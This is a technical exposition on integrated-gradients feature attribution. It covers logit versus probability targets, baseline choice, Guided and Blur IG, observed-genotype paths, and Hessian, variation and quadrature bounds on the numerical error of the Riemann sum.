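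Probabilities can suppress these late gradients, but only when the probability gets close to 1. Their more reliable advantage is that the model's predictions don't determine the logits. Adding the same function of the input, $t(x)$, to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever $t$ is. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this freedom.

That paper adds the same term $t$ to every logit of an image classifier, where $t$ depends on units in one corner of the last pooling layer. Heat maps made with the gradient method Grad-CAM become badly distorted for the logit but stay the same for the probability.

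Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that integrated gradients should use only probabilities. Their argument does not require this restriction, because $t$ cancels in the difference between two logits. A user can therefore attribute $z_c - z_k$ to learn what favours class $c$ over class $k$. $t$ also cancels in the logarithm of the probability, which Lerma and Lucas suggest as a third option.

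The experimental evidence doesn't settle whether to explain the probability or the logit. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM's heat map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit map of the chosen class and those of the other classes, which removes regions that support a competing class. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. A doctor who acts on a predicted probability probably wants that probability explained, while the logit difference is more useful to someone debugging a confusion between two labels.

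### What to compare the input with

The running example, $F = x_1 x_2 + x_1$ at the input $(2,3)$, gives different answers for different baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| $(0,3)$ | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| $(2,0)$ | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The attributions in every row satisfy completeness. With the baseline $(0,3)$, $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0, as does any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. But setting $x_2$ to 0 in the input would lower the output from 8 to 2.

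Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score, so that the attributions sum to roughly the output itself. This makes sense for a probability, but a logit of zero has no special meaning, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because an image that does contain signal can still score near zero. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" down to zero. If that image serves as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions still sum to the elephant score, but they can contain artefacts of the microscope picture.

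A black image meets both conditions for most photographs, but it gives dark features little credit. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects it for skin cancer because melanomas are dark, so the lesion itself would get almost no credit. A dataset average has the same problem with pixels of average colour, and a blurred copy of the input has it with smooth areas that blurring leaves unchanged. Averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline avoids the problem, since no pixel equals both.

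Noise rarely matches the input anywhere, but *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that noise images, like black ones, are outliers for a network trained on photographs. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, add that noise introduces light and dark spots, which they blame for spurious attribution outside the starfish in one picture.

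Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text models. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector represents the limiting case of an unimportant word. For their translation system, the baseline sets the embedding of every token to zero except the start and end markers.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* offers evidence on how much the baseline matters in practice. It compares attributions from ordinary integrated gradients with regions that people had marked. A score of 1 means that every pixel inside a marked region ranks above every pixel outside it, and a score of 0.5 is what chance would give.

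| Images | Black | Black and white | Two noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retinas | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Noise was the best baseline for photographs but the worst for retinal images. The ranking varies even for photographs. On ImageNet with a different network, Xu and colleagues got 0.729 for black and white, 0.710 for black and 0.709 for noise.

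*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found a larger effect with DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines with its own variant of integrated gradients and found no ranking that held across networks. Replacing the average colour with uniform noise reduced the overlap with the object from 0.123 to 0.091 for one network and raised it from 0.156 to 0.166 for another.

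The choice of baseline may matter less for hidden layers than for inputs. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which attributes a class logit to concepts through hidden feature maps, got largely the same ordering of images with zero, average and noise baselines. For inputs, it seems best to treat each baseline as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) does. If several assumptions are plausible, the user should check whether the conclusion holds under each.

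### Guided IG and Blur IG

Along a straight path, the output's partial derivatives can stay large even where the output hardly changes, and this can give irrelevant pixels attribution. Guided IG, the method in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, is meant to avoid this by choosing the path step by step. At each step, it takes the features that haven't yet reached their input values and moves only the tenth with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.

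In the running example, the slopes at $(0,0)$ are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first. Its slope stays at 0 as it moves from 0 to 3. Then $x_1$ moves from 0 to 2 with slope 4. Guided IG therefore attributes 8 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while the straight line attributes 5 and 3. The product depends on both features, but $x_1$ gets all the credit for it because $x_1$ moves last. Concentrating shared credit like this may partly explain why Guided IG's heat maps look cleaner.

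With a black baseline, Guided IG raised the ImageNet score from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal images it scored only 0.619, against 0.833 for the straight line. Forcing the path to return to the line at 20 evenly spaced points raised the score to 0.863. Guided IG also has to compute each image's path one step at a time rather than in parallel.

Guided IG keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance, but it gives up linearity and guarantees symmetry only in some cases.

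Blur IG, from Xu and colleagues, starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. If $L(\alpha)$ is the image at blur level $\alpha$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \partial_i F(L(\alpha)) \, \frac{dL_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

On a path from a blurred image to the original, a black pixel among lighter ones starts out grey and darkens, so it can receive attribution. A pixel with the same value at both ends of the path can also receive some if light from a bright neighbour spreads into it in between. Xu and colleagues say the method needs no baseline, but the user still has to choose the maximum blur, and the attributions sum to the change in the output score between that blurred image and the original.

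Gaussian blur creates no new edges or spots, which removes the noise problem. The path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises something. For a steel arch bridge, most of the credit built up while the image was still coarse, whereas for a Maltese dog it built up near the end. For an eggnog container, Blur IG highlighted the label while the straight-line path highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, so Blur IG was probably right to highlight the label.

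Xu and colleagues report a small advantage for Blur IG on ImageNet, where it scored 0.738, against 0.729 for the straight-line path with black and white baselines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* reports a Blur IG score of 0.662 on ImageNet, below the straight-line path with two noise baselines.

Blur IG satisfies completeness and linearity but not symmetry. Two interchangeable pixels with equal values at both ends of the path can have different neighbours, so blurring can brighten or darken them differently along it. Xu and colleagues accept this because the symmetry axiom doesn't account for where pixels lie in an image.

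### A path through observed genotypes

Some models accept no values between the baseline and the input. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) studies a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network looks up a learned vector for each number. It has no vector for half a copy, so the path has to run between the learned vectors. A straight line between them passes through combinations that nobody in the data carries.

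One method links each person in the training data to the five people with the most similar genotypes. It then finds the shortest route through these links from a healthy person to the patient, connects consecutive people on the route with straight segments, and averages the attributions over several healthy starting points. Completeness holds because each route is continuous.

A variant with the same value at both ends of such a route could still get credit if it changed and changed back along the way. To prevent this, Niwarthana and colleagues allow only intermediate people who match both ends wherever the ends agree. If there are none, the method uses the straight line. This rule is hard to reconcile with their figures. A patient and a healthy starting person differ at 612 variants on average, so an intermediate person would have to match both at the other 1,042. That should almost never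 happen among about 150 training subjects, yet they report routes with 4.1 segments on average. That average may describe routes found without the rule, so there is some doubt about which paths produced the results.

The reported differences are large. The new path and the straight line shared only 38 of their top 100 variants. The step-to-step variance of the gradient was 0.09 on the new path and 0.87 on the straight line. The experimenters also reset the top-ranked variants one by one and measured the area under the curve of the falling prediction, where lower is better. The area was 0.39 for the new path, 0.48 for the straight line and 0.39 for a Shapley method that used observed genotypes. The test set is a tenth of the 217-person cohort, so these comparisons rest on roughly 22 people.

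A simulation with 30 planted causal variants gives clearer evidence. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.018 at chance.

| Simulated effects | Training subjects | Straight line | Observed genotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-additive | 200 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Non-additive | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Additive | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The new path helps mainly when variants interact. With 200 subjects, close to the size of the real cohort, neither path reliably finds the planted variants, so Niwarthana and colleagues treat their rankings for real patients as weak evidence about individual variants.

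The method lacks symmetry, because equally important variants can change on different segments. It also lacks implementation invariance, as do straight-line attributions computed on embeddings, because networks with the same predictions can have different embeddings.

### Changing the speed but not the path

Guided IG, Blur IG and the genotype method visit different points from the straight line, so their exact attributions differ from it. Moving along the same line at a different speed has no such effect. Let $\alpha = s(t)$, where $s$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Substitution gives

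$$\Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(x' + s(t)\Delta\big)\, s'(t)\, dt = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + \alpha\Delta)\, d\alpha .$$

In the running example with $s(t) = t^2$, the attribution of $x_1$ is $2\int_0^1 (3t^2+1)\,2t\,dt = 5$, as before. However, a two-point sum at $t = 1/4$ and $t = 3/4$ gives 5 at constant speed and 4.625 with $s(t) = t^2$. Both sums approach 5 as the number of points grows. A well-chosen speed can therefore reduce the numerical error, for example by placing more points where a probability rises steeply, but it can't fix a bad baseline or keep the path away from unrealistic inputs.

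The sum must include the factor $s'(t)$. A plain average of the gradients at unevenly spaced points leaves it out. With $s(t) = t^2$, the attributions then converge to 4 and 2 instead of 5 and 3. They add up to 6 instead of 8, so a completeness check catches the mistake.

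## Bounding the error of a finite sum with the Hessian

In practice, integrated gradients approximates its integral with a sum over finitely many points on the path. The error comes from changes in the gradient between these points, and the Hessian measures how fast the gradient changes. A bound on the Hessian along the path therefore gives a bound on the error. For the usual sum, this error bound is inversely proportional to the step count $m$. Bounding the Hessian is hard because a ReLU network's curvature is concentrated at kinks, where the Hessian doesn't exist, and for large smooth networks the provable bounds are usually far too loose to be useful.

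### The error in the total

Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the gradient at the points $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$ and take a plain average:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{(m)} = \Delta_i \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \partial_i F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}\Delta\right).$$

Each gradient stands in for the stretch of path just before it, so this is a right-endpoint sum.

Start with the sum of all the attributions. Let $\varphi(\alpha) = \nabla F(x' + \alpha\Delta)\cdot\Delta$ be the rate at which the output changes along the path. Its integral from 0 to 1 is $F(x) - F(x')$, and the computer replaces that integral with the average of $\varphi(k/m)$. By the chain rule, the derivative of $\varphi$ is

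$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} \Delta_i H_{ij} \Delta_j = \Delta^\top H \Delta ,$$

with $H$ taken at the point $x' + \alpha\Delta$. Let $C$ be the largest value of $|\Delta^\top H\Delta|$ on the path. On the $k$-th stretch the computer uses $\varphi(k/m)$ throughout. Since $\varphi$ never changes faster than $C$, this value is off by at most $C(k/m - \alpha)$ at the point $\alpha$. Over the whole stretch the error is at most

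$$\int_{(k-1)/m}^{k/m} C\left(\tfrac{k}{m} - \alpha\right) d\alpha = \frac{C}{2m^2}.$$

There are $m$ stretches, so

$$\Big|\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{(m)} - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\Big| \le \frac{\max|\Delta^\top H \Delta|}{2m}.$$

The left side is the completeness gap. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical error in the total for any continuously differentiable $F$. If the points are unevenly spaced, and interval $k$ has length $h_k$ and largest curvature $C_k$, the same argument gives the bound $\tfrac12\sum_k C_k h_k^2$.

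Doubling the number of steps $m$ halves the bound. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that, for its own variant of the method, the relative gap also roughly halved with each doubling on a synthetic problem with 100 features.

### The error in each feature

For feature $i$, the integrand is $\Delta_i\,\partial_i F$ and its derivative along the path is $\Delta_i (H\Delta)_i$. The same steps give

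$$\big|\mathrm{IG}_i^{(m)} - \mathrm{IG}_i\big| \le \frac{|\Delta_i|\,\max|(H\Delta)_i|}{2m}.$$

The error in the total can be much smaller than the errors in the individual attributions, because they can cancel. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $\Delta^\top H \Delta = 2 - 2 = 0$, and the attributions sum to the correct total of 0 for every $m$. But the individual attributions are $1 + 1/m$ and $-1 - 1/m$ instead of the exact values, 1 and −1.

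A single number can limit all the feature errors together. Suppose the spectral norm of $H$ is at most $L$ everywhere on the path. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, so the gradient changes by at most $L\|\Delta\|$ per unit of $\alpha$. Let $d$ be the vector of errors in the average gradient, with one entry per feature. Replacing $\varphi$ by the whole gradient in the argument above gives

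$$\|d\| \le \frac{L\|\Delta\|}{2m}.$$

The attribution of feature $i$ is off by $\Delta_i d_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $\sum_i |a_i b_i| \le \|a\|\,\|b\|$ for any two vectors, so

$$\sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}_i^{(m)} - \mathrm{IG}_i\big| = \sum_i |\Delta_i d_i| \le \|\Delta\|\,\|d\| \le \frac{L\|\Delta\|^2}{2m}.$$

This bound also applies to the completeness gap, which cannot exceed the summed absolute errors. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ we have $L = 2$ and $\|\Delta\|^2 = 2$, so the bound is $2/m$. This equals the summed error, so no smaller constant would work in general. Summing the separate feature bounds can give a larger number, because each $(H\Delta)_i$ may peak at a different point on the path.

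Niwarthana and colleagues state the same bound for each segment of their genotype paths, but they don't know $L$ for their network.

### One step is a Taylor expansion

At $m = 1$ the only point is the input, and the method reduces to multiplying the gradient there by $\Delta$. Taylor's theorem, applied at $x$ and looking back towards the baseline, says that

$$F(x') = F(x) - \nabla F(x)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H(\xi)\Delta$$

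for some point $\xi$ on the line. So gradient times $\Delta$ misses the total by half of $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ at $\xi$, and $L\|\Delta\|^2/2$ is the usual bound on the Taylor remainder. With $m$ steps, the method makes a fresh expansion on each stretch. Each stretch is $1/m$ as long, so its remainder is at most $1/m^2$ of the original bound, and adding up $m$ of them leaves $1/m$.

The size of $L$ is hard to interpret without the scale of the output, because multiplying $F$ by ten multiplies the Hessian and the error by ten but leaves the percentage error unchanged. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient and bound the relative Taylor remainder with half the largest such ratio. Their inequality holds only approximately, for short moves. For example, $e^x$ has a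 ratio of 1 everywhere, so the inequality gives a remainder of at most 0.5 for a move from 0 to 1, but the actual remainder is $e - 2 \approx 0.72$ because the gradient grows along the way.

The move from baseline to input is usually long, so it's safer to divide by the total change. Define the curvature ratio

$$r = \frac{\max|\Delta^\top H\Delta|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}.$$

The gap is then at most a fraction $r/(2m)$ of the total. For example, with a ratio of $r = 10$ and $m = 100$ steps, the error is at most 5%.

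### The running example

For $F = x_1x_2 + x_1$ from $(0,0)$ to $(2,3)$, the gradient on the path is $(3\alpha + 1,\; 2\alpha)$. Since the numbers $k/m$ average to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2m}$, the right-endpoint sum gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1^{(m)} = 2\left(3\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2m}\right) + 1\right) = 5 + \frac3m, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2^{(m)} = 3\cdot 2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{2m}\right) = 3 + \frac3m .$$

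| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 5.05 | 3.05 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| exact | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Everywhere on the path, $H\Delta = (3, 2)$ and $\Delta^\top H\Delta = 12$. The bound on the total is $12/(2m) = 6/m$, and each feature's bound is $3/m$. These bounds equal the actual errors because the curvature is constant and all the errors have the same sign. Reducing the gap to 5% of the total, or 0.4, takes 15 steps. At that point $x_1$ is off by 4% and $x_2$ by almost 7%, so keeping the total within 5% does not keep every feature within 5%.

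With the spectral norm, $L = 1$ and $\|\Delta\|^2 = 13$, so the bound is $6.5/m$ and 17 steps are needed to guarantee the target accuracy. This bound is slightly larger because $\Delta$ doesn't point exactly in the direction of greatest curvature.

Evaluating the gradient once, at the midpoint $\alpha = 1/2$, is more accurate than any of these sums. The gradient there is $(2.5,\; 1)$, and multiplying by $\Delta$ gives exactly 5 and 3.

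### Better rules for smooth networks

The midpoint rule evaluates the gradient in the middle of each stretch. The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each stretch, which takes $m + 1$ evaluations for $m$ stretches.

If we know only that the curvature is at most $C$, both rules halve the bound. Under the midpoint rule no point is further than half a stretch from its sample, and the error on a stretch is at most

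$$2\int_0^{1/(2m)} C\,t\,dt = \frac{C}{4m^2}.$$

For the trapezoid rule, integration by parts turns the error on a subinterval with midpoint $c$ into an integral of $(\alpha - c)\,\varphi'(\alpha)$, which has the same bound. Summing the bounds over all subintervals and using $C \le L\|\Delta\|^2$ shows that the total error is at most $L\|\Delta\|^2/(4m)$.

The midpoint and trapezoid rules are much more accurate when the curvature changes gradually. Let $M_3$ be a bound on $|\varphi''|$, the size of the third derivative of $F$ along the path. Around the centre $c$ of a subinterval, $\varphi$ is a straight line plus a remainder of size at most $\tfrac12 M_3 (\alpha - c)^2$. The midpoint rule's errors for the line on the two sides of the centre cancel, so only the remainder contributes, and it adds an error of at most $M_3/(24m^3)$ per subinterval. The bound for the trapezoid rule is twice as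 large.

| Rule | Only $L$ known | $M_3$ known |
|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint | $L\|\Delta\|^2/(2m)$ | still of order $1/m$ |
| Midpoint | $L\|\Delta\|^2/(4m)$ | $M_3/(24m^2)$ |
| Trapezoid | $L\|\Delta\|^2/(4m)$ | $M_3/(12m^2)$ |

For large $m$, the right-endpoint sum has an error close to $(\varphi(1) - \varphi(0))/(2m)$, however smooth $F$ is, because the errors within each subinterval don't cancel.

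Gaussian processes are useful for testing approximation rules because their integrated gradients can have an exact formula. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) compared three rules with the exact attributions on a wine dataset, and the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule were both markedly more accurate than the right-endpoint sum. However, the paper's formula for Simpson's rule weights the two ends and the middle of each interval by 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, whereas the correct weights are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The paper's formula is the trapezoid rule with twice as many intervals, so the comparison may not have tested Simpson's rule.

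Gauss–Legendre rules choose both the positions and the weights of the points. With $m$ points, the rule is exact for polynomial integrands of degree at most $2m - 1$. The one-point rule is the midpoint rule, which is why one evaluation was enough for the linear integrand of the running example. Feng and colleagues built a graph network from sums, products and squares only, so that its logit is a polynomial in the inputs. Each block at most doubles the degree. With four blocks, the logit has degree at most 16 and the integrand at most 15, so eight points integrate it exactly. In their tests, the gap fell to the level of rounding error. The guarantee covers the logit but not the probability, because softmax isn't a polynomial.

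Few networks are polynomials, but many are analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point. For such integrands *A staggered discontinuous Galerkin neural network method with a computable error decomposition* (2026), which concerns differential equations, cites an error bound for the rule with $q$ points on the interval from −1 to 1:

$$\frac{64}{15}\cdot\frac{M\rho^{-2(q-1)}}{\rho^2 - 1}.$$

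The number $\rho > 1$ sets the size of an ellipse around the interval in the complex plane. Inside this ellipse, the integrand must be analytic and have absolute value below $M$. Each extra point shrinks the bound by a factor of $\rho^2$, so how fast the bound shrinks depends on how large the ellipse can be while the integrand still meets these conditions.

For a steep sigmoid, $\rho$ isn't very large. In the earlier example of a probability whose logit difference rises from −10 to 30, the integrand is $\varphi(\alpha) = 40\,\sigma'(40\alpha - 10)$, which has a narrow peak at $\alpha = 0.25$. The sigmoid has singularities at $\pm i\pi$, and the factor of 40 brings them close to the path, so $\rho$ is just under 1.2 and each extra Gauss–Legendre point removes only about 30% of the error. Evenly spaced points do better, removing about 39% each until the error is far below 1%, because Gauss–Legendre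 crowds its points towards the ends of the path, away from the peak. *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) therefore goes too far in calling Gaussian quadrature the fastest method for one-dimensional integrals without an analytical solution. Attributing the logit instead would make the integrand constant, so a single point would give the exact integral.

### Kinks

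The bounds so far assume that the gradient never jumps. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at every kink and is constant in between, so the Hessian of a logit is zero wherever it exists. The bound on the error is then zero even for a single step, but the actual error can be larger. For the one-unit network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from 0 to 2, one step gives 0 instead of 1.

The curvature is still there, concentrated at the kinks. *Exact Integration of ReLU-type Neural Networks for Solving PDEs* (2026) describes a similar situation in training, where the derivatives of the network's step-shaped gradients are Dirac deltas, infinitely narrow spikes at the kinks. Software that computes second derivatives point by point returns 0 on either side of a spike and misses it.

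A bound that survives kinks uses the total variation of the integrand, $V$, which is the sum of all its rises and falls along the path, jumps included. On the $k$-th stretch, $\varphi(\alpha)$ differs from $\varphi(k/m)$ by at most the variation $V_k$ within that stretch. The stretch has length $1/m$, so it contributes an error of at most $V_k/m$, and the whole sum is off by at most

$$\frac{V_1 + \dots + V_m}{m} = \frac{V}{m}.$$

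In the one-unit example, the integrand is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so $V = 2$. When $m$ is even, one point lands on the kink, where software usually returns a slope of 0. The sum is then $1 - 2/m$, and its error of $2/m$ equals the bound. When $m$ is odd, the error is $1/m$. Applying the same reasoning to half of each subinterval gives an error bound of $V/(2m)$ for the midpoint and trapezoid rules. For feature $i$, the variation of $\Delta_i\,\partial_i F$ replaces $V$ in these bounds.

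If $F$ is smooth, $V$ is the integral of $|\Delta^\top H\Delta|$ over the path, so it depends on the average curvature, whereas the earlier bound depends on the maximum. $V/m$ is at most twice the earlier bound, and it can be far smaller when the curvature is concentrated. For example, suppose we replace the ReLU in the one-unit network with softplus, $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, whose bend gets sharper as $\beta$ grows. The largest value of $|\Delta^\top H\Delta|$ is then $\beta$. At $\beta = 100$, the earlier bound is $50/m$, while $V/m$ is below $2/m$.

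If $\varphi$ only rises or only falls along the path, then $V = |\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)|$, which takes only two gradients to compute. The left- and right-endpoint sums then lie on either side of the true integral, and *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses this fact to bound the error for a one-layer softplus network. It also shows that a smaller $\beta$ speeds up convergence. For a network with one hidden layer, $F = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x + b_j)$, a straight line crosses each unit's kink at most once, so $V$ is at most the sum of $|a_j|\,|w_j\cdot\Delta|$ over the units that switch on or off between baseline and input. In a deeper network a unit can switch many times along the path, and no such simple sum exists.

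High-order rules lose their advantage at kinks because they rely on derivatives that don't exist there. *Learning to Integrate* (2025) reports rather inaccurate results from combining a high-order rule for many dimensions with ReLU networks, and uses softplus instead.

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the whole path lies on a kink, no numerical check reveals a problem. The software breaks the tie the same way at every point, so the computed integrand is constant, $V$ is 0, and the attributions sum to exactly 1 for every $m$, however arbitrary the split between the features. Moving the input slightly off the diagonal gives all the credit to whichever feature is larger. Lundstrom and colleagues use a similar function, $|x_1 - x_2|$, to show that an arbitrarily small change in the input can swap attributions of 1 and −1. They also prove that such jumps are impossible if some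 finite $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes.

### How many steps the bounds ask for

The steep sigmoid shows how cautious these bounds are. Its largest curvature is $|\varphi'| \approx 154$, its variation is 20 (it rises from almost 0 to 10 and falls back), and its third-derivative limit is $M_3 = 8{,}000$. The total is 1. To guarantee an error of at most 5%, the bounds require:

| Rule | From the largest curvature | From $V$ | From $M_3$ |
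|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint | 1,540 | 400 | – |
| Midpoint | 770 | 200 | 82 |
| Trapezoid | 770 | 200 | 116 |

The right-endpoint sum actually stays within 5% from 13 steps onwards. It overestimates where the integrand rises and underestimates where it falls, and these errors nearly cancel, but the bounds must allow for all of them having the same sign. With fewer steps, the result depends on where the points land. At $m = 4$ one point lands on the top of the peak and the sum is 2.5, while at $m = 2$ both points miss the peak and the sum is 0.001.

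### Estimating the curvature

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the Hessian has about 23 billion entries, but the bounds depend only on the vector $H\Delta$ along the path. Multiplying the $i$-th entry of this vector by $\Delta_i$ gives the curvature for feature $i$, and summing over the features gives $\Delta^\top H\Delta$.

The cheapest estimate uses gradients that the sum has already computed. If $F$ is smooth, then

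$$m\left[\nabla F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}\Delta\right) - \nabla F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k-1}{m}\Delta\right)\right]$$

is exactly the average of $H\Delta$ over the $k$-th stretch. The only extra cost is one gradient at the baseline.

A Hessian–vector product gives $H\Delta$ at a single point. According to *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), it measures how the gradient changes along one chosen direction without constructing the full Hessian. The software computes it by taking the gradient of the scalar $\nabla F\cdot\Delta$, which requires a second backward pass through the network. Estimating $L$, rather than the curvature along $\Delta$, requires repeating the product with different vectors until they converge to the direction that the Hessian stretches most.

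In a ReLU network, the Hessian–vector product of a logit is zero almost everywhere, so it misses the kinks where the gradient jumps. Differences between gradients do detect these jumps, but dividing them by the distance between the points is misleading, because the quotient at a jump grows without limit as the distance shrinks. It's better to leave the differences undivided and sum $|\varphi(k/m) - \varphi((k-1)/m)|$ over the path, which estimates $V$.

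None of these estimates guarantees a bound on the error. The largest value among sampled points can't exceed the largest value on the path, and the sampled variation can't exceed $V$, so both can be too low but never too high. For the steep sigmoid with $m = 2$, the rates at the three points 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0.002, 0.002 and 0. Their variation gives an estimated error of at most 0.001, but the actual error is 0.999. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the known total would reveal this error, but there is no such total for checking each feature separately.

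A guaranteed error bound has to account for the gradient between the sample points. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) does this by using interval arithmetic to compute, for a whole box of inputs, an interval that contains every value of each partial derivative in the box. Suppose the interval for feature $i$ on one stretch of the path has width $s$. Both the sampled partial derivative and its true average over the stretch lie in this interval, so the stretch contributes an error of at most $|\Delta_i|\,s/m$. This works for ReLU networks too. The paper also tests whether a box lies inside one linear piece of a ReLU network. If it does, the gradient is constant there and a single evaluation is exact.

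### Bounds from the layers

Another way to get a guaranteed $L$ is to bound the curvature of each layer and combine the results. For a chain of functions of one variable, $f = f_N \circ \dots \circ f_1$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\prod_{j<i} f_j' ,$$

with each derivative taken at the value that reaches its layer. The bend in layer $i$ counts in proportion to how much the earlier layers have stretched the input. Srinivas and colleagues extend this to real layers by replacing slopes with norms, at the price of an extra factor equal to the width of each layer. Linear layers have no curvature of their own, and for softplus the ratio of second to first derivative is at most $\beta$, so the bound needs no data at all.

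But it multiplies the worst case of every layer, as if each one stretched the direction that the previous layers had stretched most. For example, twenty linear layers that alternately multiply $(x_1, x_2)$ by $(2, \tfrac12)$ and by $(\tfrac12, 2)$ return the input unchanged, but each has norm 2, so the product of the norms is $2^{20}$, about a million. If a softplus unit follows, its second derivative scales with the square of the stretch, so the bound on the Hessian is about a trillion times too large. Using that bound as $L$ would give about a trillion times too many steps.

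Srinivas and colleagues use networks with batch normalization layers, and the product of these layers' norms grows exponentially with depth. During training they therefore penalise a sum of logarithms instead of the product. The bound is still useful for training, because reducing every term makes the network less curved. They leave out self-attention, so the result doesn't directly cover transformers.

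### Measured curvature

Few measurements of curvature along integrated-gradients paths have been published. The clearest come from Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, who took differences between successive gradients at 128 points for 200 ImageNet photographs and averaged the absolute differences over all pixels. The network was Inception-v3, which has ReLU units, so their measurements include jumps in the gradient. On the straight path from a black image, the curvature peaks near $\alpha = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. On the Blur IG path, it peaks near 0.8, when most of the sharpening happens. The curves for individual photographs had similar shapes.

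They report the shape of the curvature more fully than its size, but the size follows roughly from their errors. On about 40,000 photographs the average gap, as a fraction of the total, was:

| Steps | Relative gap | $2m \times$ gap |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 23 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 24 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 21 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 17 |

Since the relative gap is at most $r/(2m)$, the last column is a lower bound on the average curvature ratio $r$. This average is at least about 24 in Inception-v3, compared with 1.5 in the running example. The true maximum is probably much higher, because the gap is only what remains after errors of opposite sign cancel. With kinks there is no finite $r$, and half the column is a lower bound on $V$ relative to the total.

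The same calculation for the genotype network of Niwarthana and colleagues gives only about 1. Their gap along the straight-line path fell from 0.052 with 10 steps to 0.011 with 50, close to the fivefold drop the bound predicts.

The gap can also vary widely between inputs to the same model. On a gene-expression dataset with 6,941 features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* found a median gap of 0.003 for ordinary integrated gradients, but the largest gap was about 200,000 times the smallest. Some of that spread must come from errors that happened to cancel in the smallest gaps. Even so, a step count that works for a typical input may be much too low for an unusual one. The baseline also affects how many steps are needed. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

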